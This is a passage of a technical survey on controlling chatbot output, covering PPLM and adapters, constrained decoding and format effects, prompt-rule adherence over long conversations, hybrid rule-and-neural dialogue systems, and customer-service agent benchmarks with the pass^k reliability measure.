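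Nobody can run a classifier on every possible reply, so *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that uses the classifier to adjust the language model's internal activations as it generates text. PPLM doesn't require further training of the language model. The classifier can be a list of words or a single trained layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the language model.

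Madotto (2021), in *Taming the Beast*, a doctoral thesis, applied PPLM to the chatbot DialoGPT. As the model reads the conversation, it stores a set of numbers $F$ that later tokens draw on. Before each new token, the program calculates which small change $\Delta F$ would make the attribute more probable, and takes several steps in that direction:

$$\Delta F \leftarrow \Delta F + \alpha \frac{\nabla_{\Delta F} \log p(a \mid F + \Delta F)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta F} \log p(a \mid F + \Delta F) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

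The developer chooses the step size $\alpha$, the number of steps and the scaling exponent $\gamma$. A second term pulls the model back towards its original probabilities to keep the replies fluent, but they still stopped being fluent with too many steps or too large a step size.

All this calculation is slow. On Madotto's graphics card, PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token, so a reply of 20 tokens would take about 50 minutes. Madotto therefore had PPLM write replies in advance and used them to train adapters, small modules inserted after each layer of the network. An adapter adds less than 1.5% to the number of parameters, and the rest of the model stays the same. Each style or topic has its own adapter, which a developer can switch on or off. With adapters, each token took 0.123 seconds.

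### How Madotto measured fluency

Madotto reports control over style and topic "without losing fluency". The thesis covers three styles (positive, negative and question) and three topics (science and technology, business, and sport). Separate classifiers checked whether replies had the intended style or topic, and the accuracy column below gives the results. Perplexity, as before, is low when a model predicts a text well. Variety is the number of different words divided by the length of the text.

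| System | Has the attribute | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 32.9% | 39.6 | 0.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 34.5% | 53.0 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 49.5% | 45.9 | 0.24 |
| Adapters | 70.0% | 41.6 | 0.17 |

The adapters more than doubled the share of replies with the attribute, while perplexity rose only 5%. But this perplexity was measured with a different language model, GPT-2, on the earlier conversation and the reply together. The earlier conversation is the same for every system, so including it makes differences between systems look smaller. If replies made up a third of the text, for example, a 5% overall rise would mean a rise of about 16% in the replies.

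Predictable wording also improves perplexity scores, and the adapters produced the least varied replies. Their negative replies relied on "horrible", "terrible" and "worst". When someone described putting up an environmentally friendly Christmas tree, the negative adapter answered, "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." The sentence is grammatical, but a chatbot that keeps producing ones like it soon sounds mechanical. Madotto acknowledges that the restricted vocabulary harms fluency, because the favoured words do not suit every conversation.

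People also compared two replies to the same conversation and chose the more human-like one, both or neither. Madotto found no significant difference between the systems, with 210 judgements per pair of systems. This is only weak evidence that the systems were equally good, because a true preference of 55 to 45 would usually have gone undetected even if every judge had picked a side, and many answered "both". The question also covered fluency and coherence together, so a gain in one could have hidden a loss in the other.

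The evidence that the control worked is better. In the same kind of comparison, judges found that the adapters kept to the requested style or topic significantly more often than any other system. However, the classifier that had guided PPLM overestimated how often they did so. It detected the attribute in 96.5% of the adapters' replies, whereas the separate classifiers detected it in 70.0%. Steering towards a classifier can produce text that scores better on that classifier than on others.

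### What a forced format guarantees

Current systems need control for a more practical purpose. When a language model calls a booking database, the database expects its input in an exact format, often JSON, which consists of named fields such as "day": "Saturday". Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, or enforce it with constrained decoding. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe constrained decoding as a mask on the model's probabilities. In the notation used above for weighted decoding, the new probability of a token $w$ is

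$$q(w) = \frac{m(w)\, P(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v} m(v)\, P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The mask $m(w)$ is 1 if the grammar allows $w$ as the next token and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the sum over all tokens $v$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. This hard constraint guarantees that every finished output follows the grammar, but not that it is correct in ways the grammar doesn't describe. For example, a grammar that requires a day of the week allows the model to output "Friday" even if the customer has just changed her booking to Saturday.

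The mask can also distort the meaning of a reply, because it checks one token at a time. Suppose a restaurant's system allows only two answers, "We are closed" and "Sorry, we are full". When a customer asks for a table, the model gives "We" a probability of 0.6, mainly because "We have a table at seven" is a likely reply, and gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.4. The grammar allows both words. After "We", the model gives "are closed" a probability of only 0.01, but the mask blocks every other continuation, so the customer reads "We are closed" 60% of the time. If the model gives "we are full" a probability of 0.9 after "Sorry", the complete answers have probabilities of 0.006 for "We are closed" and 0.36 for "Sorry, we are full". Sampling the complete answers in that proportion would produce the false claim of being closed less than 2% of the time. Some methods aim for this corrected distribution,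 but calculating it exactly is impractical for realistic grammars.

### Do forced formats make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format requirements lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of school maths problems in ordinary text, 74.7% when asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the JSON fields. A forced format often helped with classification, where the model picks from a fixed list. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better at choosing among 49 diagnoses in JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON.

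Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task where the model had to give the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning. Because the model writes from left to right, it could not use that reasoning to produce the answer.

In November 2024, Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, for .txt, which develops software for constrained decoding. Kurt pointed out that the prompts for the two conditions differed. One prompt for the structured condition told the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming a tool. The method of extracting the final answer also affected measured accuracy, with three methods giving 35%, 57% and 61% on one set of recorded answers.

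Kurt used better prompts with the same small model, Llama 3 8B, and found that constrained decoding raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on the maths problems, from 73% to 77% on last letters, and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking objects. The company has an interest in this result, and the gain on last letters was six questions out of 150. The test gives good reason to doubt that requiring valid JSON causes large losses by itself, but it is weak evidence that the requirement improves reasoning. Tam and colleagues also found small differences when they tested a newer model under strict constraints, with losses of one to three points on two tasks and a gain of three points on the third.

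Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with the mask. They gave ten models the same prompt with and without the mask, in four formats. For the six models with downloadable weights, most of the loss in accuracy came from the request, which lowered it by 3.9 percentage points on average, while the mask lowered it by another 1.6. When these models answered freely first and converted the answer to the format in a second step, they recovered most of the loss.

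Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a structured format. When a mask enforced the format, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on maths fell by 59 points with XML but rose slightly with JSON.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a less favourable result for one of the same models. The test used 100 difficult maths problems and included a control condition in which the model was told to give the same detailed content as in the JSON version, but in ordinary prose.

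| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

The last column comes from separate runs, whose results for free reasoning differed from those in the table by up to three points. Haiku lost 36 points here, but it had gained slightly from JSON in the maths test by Lee and colleagues. This is probably because Fan's format required much more, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Haiku often reached its token limit before it got to the answer. GPT-4o mini's loss of 28 points remained when the limit was four times as high.

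Fan concludes that a format hurts models that are working near their limits. This explains why formats did no harm on easy problems, but not why Haiku and Sonnet differed, since they were almost equally accurate without a format. With a format, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven problems out of 133. Formats may therefore hurt strong models too, but the loss is small.

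For a system that calls other programs, how the format is enforced matters more than the format itself. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the difficult problems in free text and 51% in plain JSON mode. When Fan made it answer with a function call, as an agent would to query a booking database, it solved only 10%, because it filled in the fields without reasoning first. To avoid this, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose in *Thinking Before Constraining* that the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software enforces the format for the rest of the same reply.

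### Rules in the prompt

The easiest way to control the output is to write rules into the prompt. A restaurant owner can do this without training a model or changing its software, and can ask for qualities such as tact that word weights and grammars can't capture. But even the instruction "Never offer a discount" only makes the model less likely to offer one.

The more rules a prompt contains, the less likely a model is to follow all of them. If a model follows any one rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of ten rules 74% of the time and all of eighty rules 9% of the time. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measured this with short essays and rules that software could check, such as a word count or a forbidden word. With 80 rules in the prompt, none of the five models wrote an essay that obeyed all of them. It made no difference how the rules were laid out or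 whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message. A company's real instructions apply to different situations, so few replies have to satisfy 80 of them at once.

A model also has to keep following a rule as the conversation continues. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models one standing rule at a time, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asked questions that invited longer answers. Most models both obeyed the rule and completed the task in 90% to 100% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 62.4%. The average across all models barely changed as the conversation got longer, falling from 90.9% at the third turn to 90.0% at the twelfth.

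Models followed rules less accurately as conversations got longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with a language model playing the user and rules taken from real chats. Averaged over eleven models, accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns with one rule and by 38% with three rules given at the start. When the user added the rules one at a time, it fell by 63%. Part of that last drop was unavoidable, because the first turn had one rule to obey and the last had three. But even once all three rules were in force, models did worse than when they had received them together. Replacing an old rule with a new one restored accuracy to its starting level, but it then declined again.

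Ten of the eleven models have downloadable weights, and the smallest have only 4 billion parameters. The best of the eleven, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule, but 40% when rules accumulated. The judge, also a language model, rejected about one in nine replies that followed the rule. Such errors lower all the scores but do not explain why later replies did worse than early ones.

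When a model breaks a rule, it can usually still repeat it. In 88.6% of the failures that Zhu and Yuan examined, the model stated the rule correctly when asked at the same point in the conversation. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found the same pattern in seven models that planned research projects with fixed limits while the user kept asking for something more novel or for one more component. After five turns, every model could restate the limits almost perfectly, but many of the final plans broke them. This resembles a model that can state that the customer wants Saturday but still books Friday, except that in Kruthof's study the user's later requests were in tension with the earlier ones.

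How often it happened depended heavily on the judge. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored the plans, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. In most of the failures Opus recorded, the plan had stretched a limit rather than clearly broken it. But human raters were stricter than the automatic judge that checked each limit, and they found a clear violation in 7.7% of plans written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure to improve.

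## Can rules choose the content and a neural model the wording?

A model can always break a rule in its prompt. Hybrid systems use rules instead of the model to make some decisions. The rules may determine which facts a reply contains, which step of the conversation comes next, or whether a finished reply reaches the user. The model words the reply, interprets the user's message, or does both.

Rüdel and Leidner (2023), in *Control in Hybrid Chatbots*, place chatbots on a scale of control from purely rule-based systems to unmodified language models. They argue that more control takes more effort, so a company might prepare answers to its most important questions by hand and let a model answer the rest from company documents. Rüdel founded a firm that sells such systems, and the paper relies on the firm's experience with customers rather than on measurements.

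### From a calendar question to a grammar of true replies

*The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Microsoft, 2022) describes a hybrid system in which rules choose the factual content. It extends the dataflow design, which translates each request into a small program. Suppose a user asks on a Monday, "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?", and the calendar has one event on Tuesday, a budget review from 10 to 11.

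The system translates the question into the program `nonEmpty(findEventsOnDate(tomorrow()))` and runs it from the inside out. This gives tomorrow's date, then the list of events on that date, then the answer that the list is not empty. The system keeps every intermediate result, so it has the date and the event as well as the "yes".

Hand-written rules then turn these results into possible replies. Each rule has a head, a body and a template with blanks. The head names the kind of phrase the rule produces, such as a sentence or a date. The body is code that checks whether the rule applies and can calculate further values. One rule in the paper applies to any search for events on a date. Its body counts the events and picks the first, and its template is "I found [number] event [date]. It's [event]."

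Every blank belongs to one particular result, and further rules list the ways to describe that result. The program keeps applying rules until each blank has at least one description. This produces a small grammar for this one reply, which might look like this in simplified form:

```
REPLY → Yes, I found one event DATE. It's EVENT.
REPLY → Looks like it.
DATE  → tomorrow  |  on Tuesday
EVENT → the budget review  |  the budget review from 10 to 11
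```

The grammar allows five replies, and all of them are true. A language model now writes the reply under constrained decoding. After "Yes, I found one event", it can continue only with "tomorrow" or "on", so it can't write "next week", however probable that is. The program keeps the five most probable beginnings at each step and extends them until it has complete replies.

The rules can be fairly crude because the model makes the finer choices. The template above would produce "I found 2 event" on a day with two meetings, since the rule does not check the number. Another template offers both "is" and "are" for naming an event's organisers. The rules could be more precise, but Fang and colleagues usually recommend leaving such choices to the model, which gives ungrammatical versions a low probability.

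Because each blank belongs to one result, the grammar also prevents errors that a simple check on the finished text would miss. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is 5, but a faulty reply gives another value from the same calculation. A filter that only checked whether the value appeared in the data would accept that reply.

However, the replies are true only as descriptions of what the program did. In another example, the speech recogniser mishears "Sarah Smith" and the system books a meeting with Tara Smith, so a truthful reply describes the wrong meeting. The paper suggests that designers make the system repeat the details in such cases so that the user can notice the mistake.

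### How the combination compared with its parts

Fang and colleagues wrote 187 rules in a matter of hours and compared three systems on 297 calendar requests. One picked a reply from the grammar at random, one used the language model without the grammar, and one used the model with the grammar. The model's input always included the program and its result. Three crowdworkers judged each reply by majority vote. The table also includes the dataset's reference replies, which experts had checked.

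| System | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Language model alone | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model restricted to the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The combination's replies were as grammatical as the model's and about as truthful as those the rules produced. It gave 28 more truthful replies than the model, far more than chance would explain. It gave only ten more relevant replies than the model, and that difference is less certain.

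The raters also marked 23 reference replies as untruthful, so the 91.6% does not mean that the rules let many false replies through. When the researchers inspected those 23, they found faulty data, raters' mistakes and tied votes. The researchers also compared 100 replies from each system with the references and found 19 false statements by the model alone and none by the combination.

The figure of 62.3% makes rules look worse than they are. These rules were written to produce true statements, with the grammar left to the model. Someone writing templates for direct use would have corrected "I found 2 event". The model also had only 220 million parameters. A current model would probably copy a time from its input more reliably, so the gap in truthfulness may be much narrower today.

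The test data also favoured the rules. They included only requests whose reference replies the rules could produce, and the people who wrote the rules had seen those requests. The test therefore cannot show how often the rules would lack a suitable reply to a new question.

Some of the truthful replies were unhelpful. When a user asked for any events during the previous March, the reference reply named one and gave its date and time. The model alone invented a different event, while the combination of grammar and model answered "Looks like it." In the sample of 100, the combination left out information from the reference in 11 replies, compared with 3 for the model alone. In 7 of those 11 cases, the model alone had stated something false, so the grammar had replaced a false answer with a true but less informative one. Fang and colleagues suggest penalising short replies during decoding.

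When the researchers removed the program's result from the model's input, the share of replies identical to the reference fell from 47% to 27% for the model alone, but only from 56% to 54% for the model combined with the grammar. The grammar still supplied the facts, so the combined system hardly needed them in the model's input.

The rules also reduced the need for training data. With 268 training examples, the rules and model together matched the reference in 39% of cases, compared with 26% for the model alone. With all 8,938 examples, the model alone reached 47%. The paper describes a few hours of writing rules as almost equivalent to the full training set, which slightly overstates the benefit on this measure.

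The researchers also wrote 14 rules for the task-oriented conversations in MultiWOZ. Two of the researchers rated 100 replies and found all of the combination's truthful, compared with 89 from an existing neural system. Only four of that system's 11 errors were inventions, and the other seven came from wrongly filled placeholders. The raters judged truth against the action the system had chosen, so a faithful description of a wrong action counted as truthful.

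### A script with gaps for a neural model

Unlike a calendar reply, most remarks in a casual chat have no result to describe. Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the fourth Alexa Prize, therefore used rules mainly to keep the conversation on course. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Chi, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) describes separate modules for topics such as food, films and news. Hand-written dialogue trees guided the conversation through each topic and left gaps for neural models to fill.

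Sometimes the tree supplied the beginning of a reply and the model finished it. After "A hoagie is a great choice! I especially love", the model added "mine with a little cheese and bacon!" Elsewhere, a model filled a blank in a template using a text about the topic. One template praised an actor's performance in a film, and the model completed it with Keanu Reeves's "ability to freeze time" in *The Matrix*. Reeves's character stops bullets rather than time, so the template ensured that the remark was a compliment but not that it was accurate.

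One of the chatbot's modules let a smaller, faster version of Blender chat freely, but the team ended these exchanges after five turns because their quality fell quickly. A current model stays fluent much longer. The chatbot also had a safety check that blocked certain words and categories. Chi and colleagues warn that a badly designed blocklist can block topics people should be able to discuss.

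Chirpy Cardinal held about 1,000 conversations a day and finished second of nine chatbots, with an average rating of 3.58 out of 5. At the end of the development period, its average was 3.55, compared with 3.47 for all teams. These ratings are for whole chatbots, so they can't show whether the neural parts improved on a pure script.

### Language models inside a state machine

More recent hybrids often use a language model to interpret what the user says. In *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) describe CALM, a system from the chatbot company Rasa. Developers write each task as a flow, a list of steps that can branch. The flow for a bank transfer collects the recipient and the amount, checks the balance, asks for confirmation and sends the money.

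The model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into commands, and ordinary software carries them out. If a user making a transfer writes "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?", the model produces one command that sets the amount to 45 and another that starts the balance flow. The software gives the balance and then returns to the transfer. If the system asks whether the user is travelling in economy class and the user replies "sadly", the command records a yes. Ready-made flows handle corrections, digressions and cancellations, so developers do not have to write them again for every task.

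This removes many of the missing transitions and forced intents that make older systems rigid. The replies are still prewritten, but a model can optionally rephrase them. If a user asks to add a partner to a credit card, "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" might become "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card." Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the new wording may not preserve the meaning. Unlike Microsoft's system, this one has no grammar to limit what the model writes.

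In a test of 71 scripted conversations, a banking assistant built with CALM and GPT-4 passed 95.8%, while a version built with Rasa's older, intent-based method passed 47.9%. The CALM version also needed fewer lines of code and data (1,169 against 1,713). However, Rasa's own staff built both versions with the test conversations as a guide, and the tests varied what users did more than how they phrased it. The paper reporting these results advises against relying too heavily on them.

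According to Rasa, CALM follows predefined logic without guessing the next step. The model's commands can start flows and fill slots but cannot rewrite a flow, so a user cannot skip the balance check by manipulating the model. But the model may misread the user's message. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026), which describes a similar combination of a rule engine and a language model, points out that the engine cannot reject a wrongly inferred value if it has the correct type.

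A formal definition of following a flowchart has the same gap. In *FloCA* (2026), a conversation follows the flowchart if each pair of successive nodes satisfies

$$(v_k, v_{k+1}) \in E \quad \text{or} \quad v_k = v_{k+1}$$

where $v_k$ is the node at turn $k$ and $E$ is the set of arrows. A conversation that chooses the wrong branch at every fork satisfies this condition, and so does one that never leaves its first question.

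### What users made of these hybrids

Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, tested a hybrid system with nine children, aged 9 to 13, who were designing robots at a summer camp. A state machine asked prewritten questions about their goals, plans and progress. After each free-text answer, the small model Llama-3.1-8B judged whether the answer was detailed enough. The state machine moved on if it was; otherwise, the model wrote a follow-up question, up to three times.

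When one child described the day's work as "coding", the model generated a follow-up question about the specifics, and the child said they had programmed the robot to move and say word problems. Nine of the 24 follow-up questions led to a fuller answer like this. The model's judgement of an answer differed from the researchers' in 13 cases, and in 12 of these it accepted a poor answer, such as "because". It correctly caught 23 poor answers, so it missed about a third of the 35 that needed a follow-up.

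Some failures came from the language model, which did not know what the children were doing. One child had worked on the robot's hair and lashes, and the model replied that this did not seem to be about the day's work. Others came from the state machine. It had no transition for a child who wanted to stop, so "leave me alone" counted as an insufficient answer and led to another question. Several children found the questions repetitive. The study did not test a version without the language model, so it can't show whether the hybrid was better than a plain script.

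Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) did make that comparison in *Controlled Yet Natural*. Their program, Lilobot, plays a bullied child so that volunteers can practise for a children's helpline. Rules track what the child believes and wants, and select replies to match. The original version answers messages it does not recognise with a stock reply, such as a request to call the child's school. In the hybrid, a language model matches messages to a list of 38 intents and writes replies modelled on the prewritten ones. If no intent fits, the model answers without the rules.

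Thirty-seven people used both versions in random order. They found the hybrid more believable and had a more positive attitude towards it. The evidence that it was more engaging was weaker, with an estimated probability of 84.5% and a range of plausible effects that included zero. The hypotheses concerned how people perceived the simulated child, so the results do not show whether the hybrid trains counsellors better. Some of the added flexibility comes from replies that the rules do not control.

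Putting a language model inside a state machine does not guarantee predictable behaviour if the transitions are uncertain. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient with five levels of dominance and five of warmth. A language model scores each message for these qualities, and the program draws the patient's next levels at random, using probabilities based on the scores, the current levels and the patient's default personality. A designer can therefore read all 25 possible personalities in advance but can't tell when each will appear. On 109 messages that experts had rated, even the best models matched the experts' score only about 30% of the time. In a trial with 40 users, the patient grew friendlier when users were friendly, but in longer conversations it occasionally returned to its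 dominant default.

### Step by step, or the whole flowchart at once

Dividing a task into steps can also reduce how much the model has to read. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs*, describe a shopping assistant that the Korean company Kakao released in December 2024. Each node of its workflow has a short prompt with only the rules for that step. At some nodes, the model also can't see most of the conversation. When it writes a message about a purchase, it receives only the purchase details, so it has less unrelated text to confuse with them.

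The researchers used 2,100 turns from 161 conversations to compare this design with a single prompt containing all the rules. In the table, accuracy means choosing the right external program and giving it suitable input. A program checked the format, and a language model helped judge accuracy.

| Model | Correct format, one prompt | Correct format, workflow | Accuracy, one prompt | Accuracy, workflow |
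|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.4% | 81.3% | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.2% | 88.2% | 62.2% | 71.1% |
| Kakao's own model | 65.5% | 95.1% | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 96.4% | 86.4% | 88.8% |

The workflow helped every model, mostly with the format. Additional training on corrected conversations then raised the accuracy of the three smaller models to between 88.4% and 89.0%. For Qwen and Gemma, this training improved accuracy much more than the workflow had.

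Testers also compared replies from Kakao's model and GPT-4o in the working service. Kakao's model did better on shopping, safety and messenger features, but in ordinary chat testers rated it at least as good as GPT-4o only 42% of the time. Interviews suggested that fluency strongly influenced the testers' ratings. Both models used the same connected systems, so this result is evidence about the models, not the workflow.

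Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, did better with the entire flowchart in its prompt than when software led it through the flowchart one node at a time. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) introduced this comparison, and Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, report results for 200 simulated customers in each of three areas. A language model rated the conversations from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or lower for completing the task counted as a failure.

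| Area | Nodes | Task score, step by step | Task score, whole flowchart | Consistency, step by step | Consistency, whole flowchart | Failures, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 4.17 | 4.53 | 4.32 | 4.96 | 24% |
| Zoom support | 14 | 4.62 | 4.92 | 4.55 | 5.00 | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 4.42 | 4.78 | 4.39 | 4.82 | 17% |

Claude played the customers and was also the main judge, but the whole-flowchart version still did best when GPT-4.1 rescored the conversations. The step-by-step version was only partly rule-based, because another call to the model chose the branch at each fork. One mistake there could send the conversation down the wrong path.

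The 24% failure rate may also be due more to this particular software than to state machines in general. Dennis and colleagues had another program guide a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, through the same travel flowchart. This combination had a lower average task score, 3.93, but failed in only 4.5% of conversations.

The two studies also measured different things. Kakao's format check counted exact violations of a rule, while the judges in the other study rated the overall quality of a conversation. An average of 4.78 for insurance claims suggests that Claude usually followed the procedure well, but it does not show that Claude never skipped a required step. The flowchart in the prompt may be enough for a company that only wants good conversations. If a step is mandatory, such as stating a cancellation fee before a booking, the company still needs software that blocks the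 booking until that step is done.

### Who writes the rules, and what they leave out

Someone still has to write that software. It took Microsoft's researchers only hours to write their 187 rules, but they had designed the method, and the rules covered one part of a calendar assistant. They expect the work to be laborious in more complex areas. *ADL* (2025), which presents another language for building chatbots, notes that CALM requires developers to define every flow, reply and conversation state explicitly. Kakao's annotators had to talk to a prototype and correct its mistakes, and Park and colleagues list the time and effort this took among the main limitations of their approach.

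*CoDial* (2025) uses language models to turn a description of a task into a program that controls the conversation. The researchers regenerated programs that contained errors and corrected some of the syntax by hand. A program that runs may still leave out a mandatory step, so a person has to compare it with the company's procedure.

Even correct rules cover only the situations their writers planned for. *FlowAgent* (2025) treats this as a conflict between compliance and flexibility, and tests agents on requests both inside and outside the written workflow. Suppose a customer in the middle of a booking asks whether the restaurant has a step at its door, and no flow covers the question. CALM can hand the customer over to a person or search the company's documents. If it searches, it can show the text it finds or let a language model write an answer from it. The rules still control the booking,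 but they do not check whether that answer is true.

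## How reliable are customer-service agents, and what do companies still script?

A customer-service agent has to understand whatever a customer types and follow company policy exactly when it cancels an order or pays a refund. The job therefore needs both the flexibility of a neural model and the control of a rule-based system.

### A simulated customer and a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and much later work builds on it. It gave language models a written policy and tools, which are functions that read or change a database. GPT-4 played the customer, following instructions hidden from the agent. The test had 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

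In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If the customer can have only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The correct outcome is to return only the bottle. After the conversation, a program checks that the database matches this outcome exactly and that the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can use any wording and look up any information during the conversation.

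The tools enforce part of the policy. For example, the exchange function rejects exchanges of orders that the shop has not yet delivered. Other rules, such as how many bags an airline passenger can check for free, exist only as text, so the agent has to apply them.

τ²-bench, released in June 2025, extended the test with 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). The agent has to get the customer to carry out steps it can't do itself. In some tasks, the right response is to refuse (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, from March 2026, added banking tasks and spoken conversations.

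### The chance of succeeding every time

A company needs its agent to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

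where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ means the average over tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With three successes in four runs, for example, three of the six possible pairs are free of failures, so the task contributes 50% to pass^2. Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls.

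For a given average success rate, an agent's pass^k (its chance of succeeding at a task k times in a row, averaged across tasks) is lowest when every task is equally difficult. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or about 43%. Another agent could also average 90% by always succeeding at half of the tasks and having an 80% chance at the other half, which gives a pass^8 of about 58%. If it always succeeded at nine tenths of the tasks and never at the rest, its pass^8 would be 90%.

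Real tasks vary a lot in difficulty. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, it would succeed in all eight attempts at a task about 2% of the time. Its measured rate, called pass^8, was just under 25%.

These differences matter because a company can find the tasks at which an agent always fails and script them or send them to staff, but it can't do this if the failures are random. However, pass^k describes repeated attempts at one task, not a typical day's work. If eight customers made randomly chosen requests, all eight would succeed about 43% of the time with any of the three agents above.

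### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

GPT-4o scored highest in 2024, with 61.2% on the shop tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0% and 10.8%. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its score fell by 4.4 percentage points on the shop tasks and 22.4 on the airline tasks. Apparently, common sense was enough for most of the shop tasks it solved, but the airline's rules were too arbitrary to guess.

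These tests are now almost too easy for current models. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from May 2026, reports that leading models routinely score above 80% in the shop, airline and telecom domains. *Tau2 Telecom*, from the tracking site LLM Stats, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%.

The banking tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads the bank's rules over 698 documents, and an average task requires 18.6 of them and 9.5 tool calls. The agent must find some of the tools in the documents before it can use them. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, for Claude Opus 4.5.

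The table also includes two results from the *Dev Set Leaderboard* of CAR-bench, a similar test for in-car assistants. The number of attempts differs between tests, so the last column is comparable only within a test.

| Test | Model | Average success | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | under 25% (8 attempts) |
| Bank, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
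| Bank, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (3 attempts) |
| In-car assistant | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (3 attempts) |

On the banking tasks, repeated success (pass^4) rose along with average success. GPT-5.2's pass^4 was 36% of its average score, and GPT-5.5's was 55%. The gap between the two measures was almost the same for both models, at 16.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 16.8 for GPT-5.5. Sierra writes that pass^4 more than doubled, which is true between these two models, but the highest pass^4 rose by about half from the 13.4% that Shi and colleagues report in their original tests.

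Average scores have risen further since then. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks the models by a single score, which doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to repeated attempts. Some of it may not, since GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 in the in-car tests but succeeded three times in a row less often.

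Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, are more pessimistic. They tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose. Their measure of reliability is broader than pass^k. It includes, for example, whether an agent copes with a reworded request and whether its stated confidence matches its results. For consistency of outcomes, they give each task a score of

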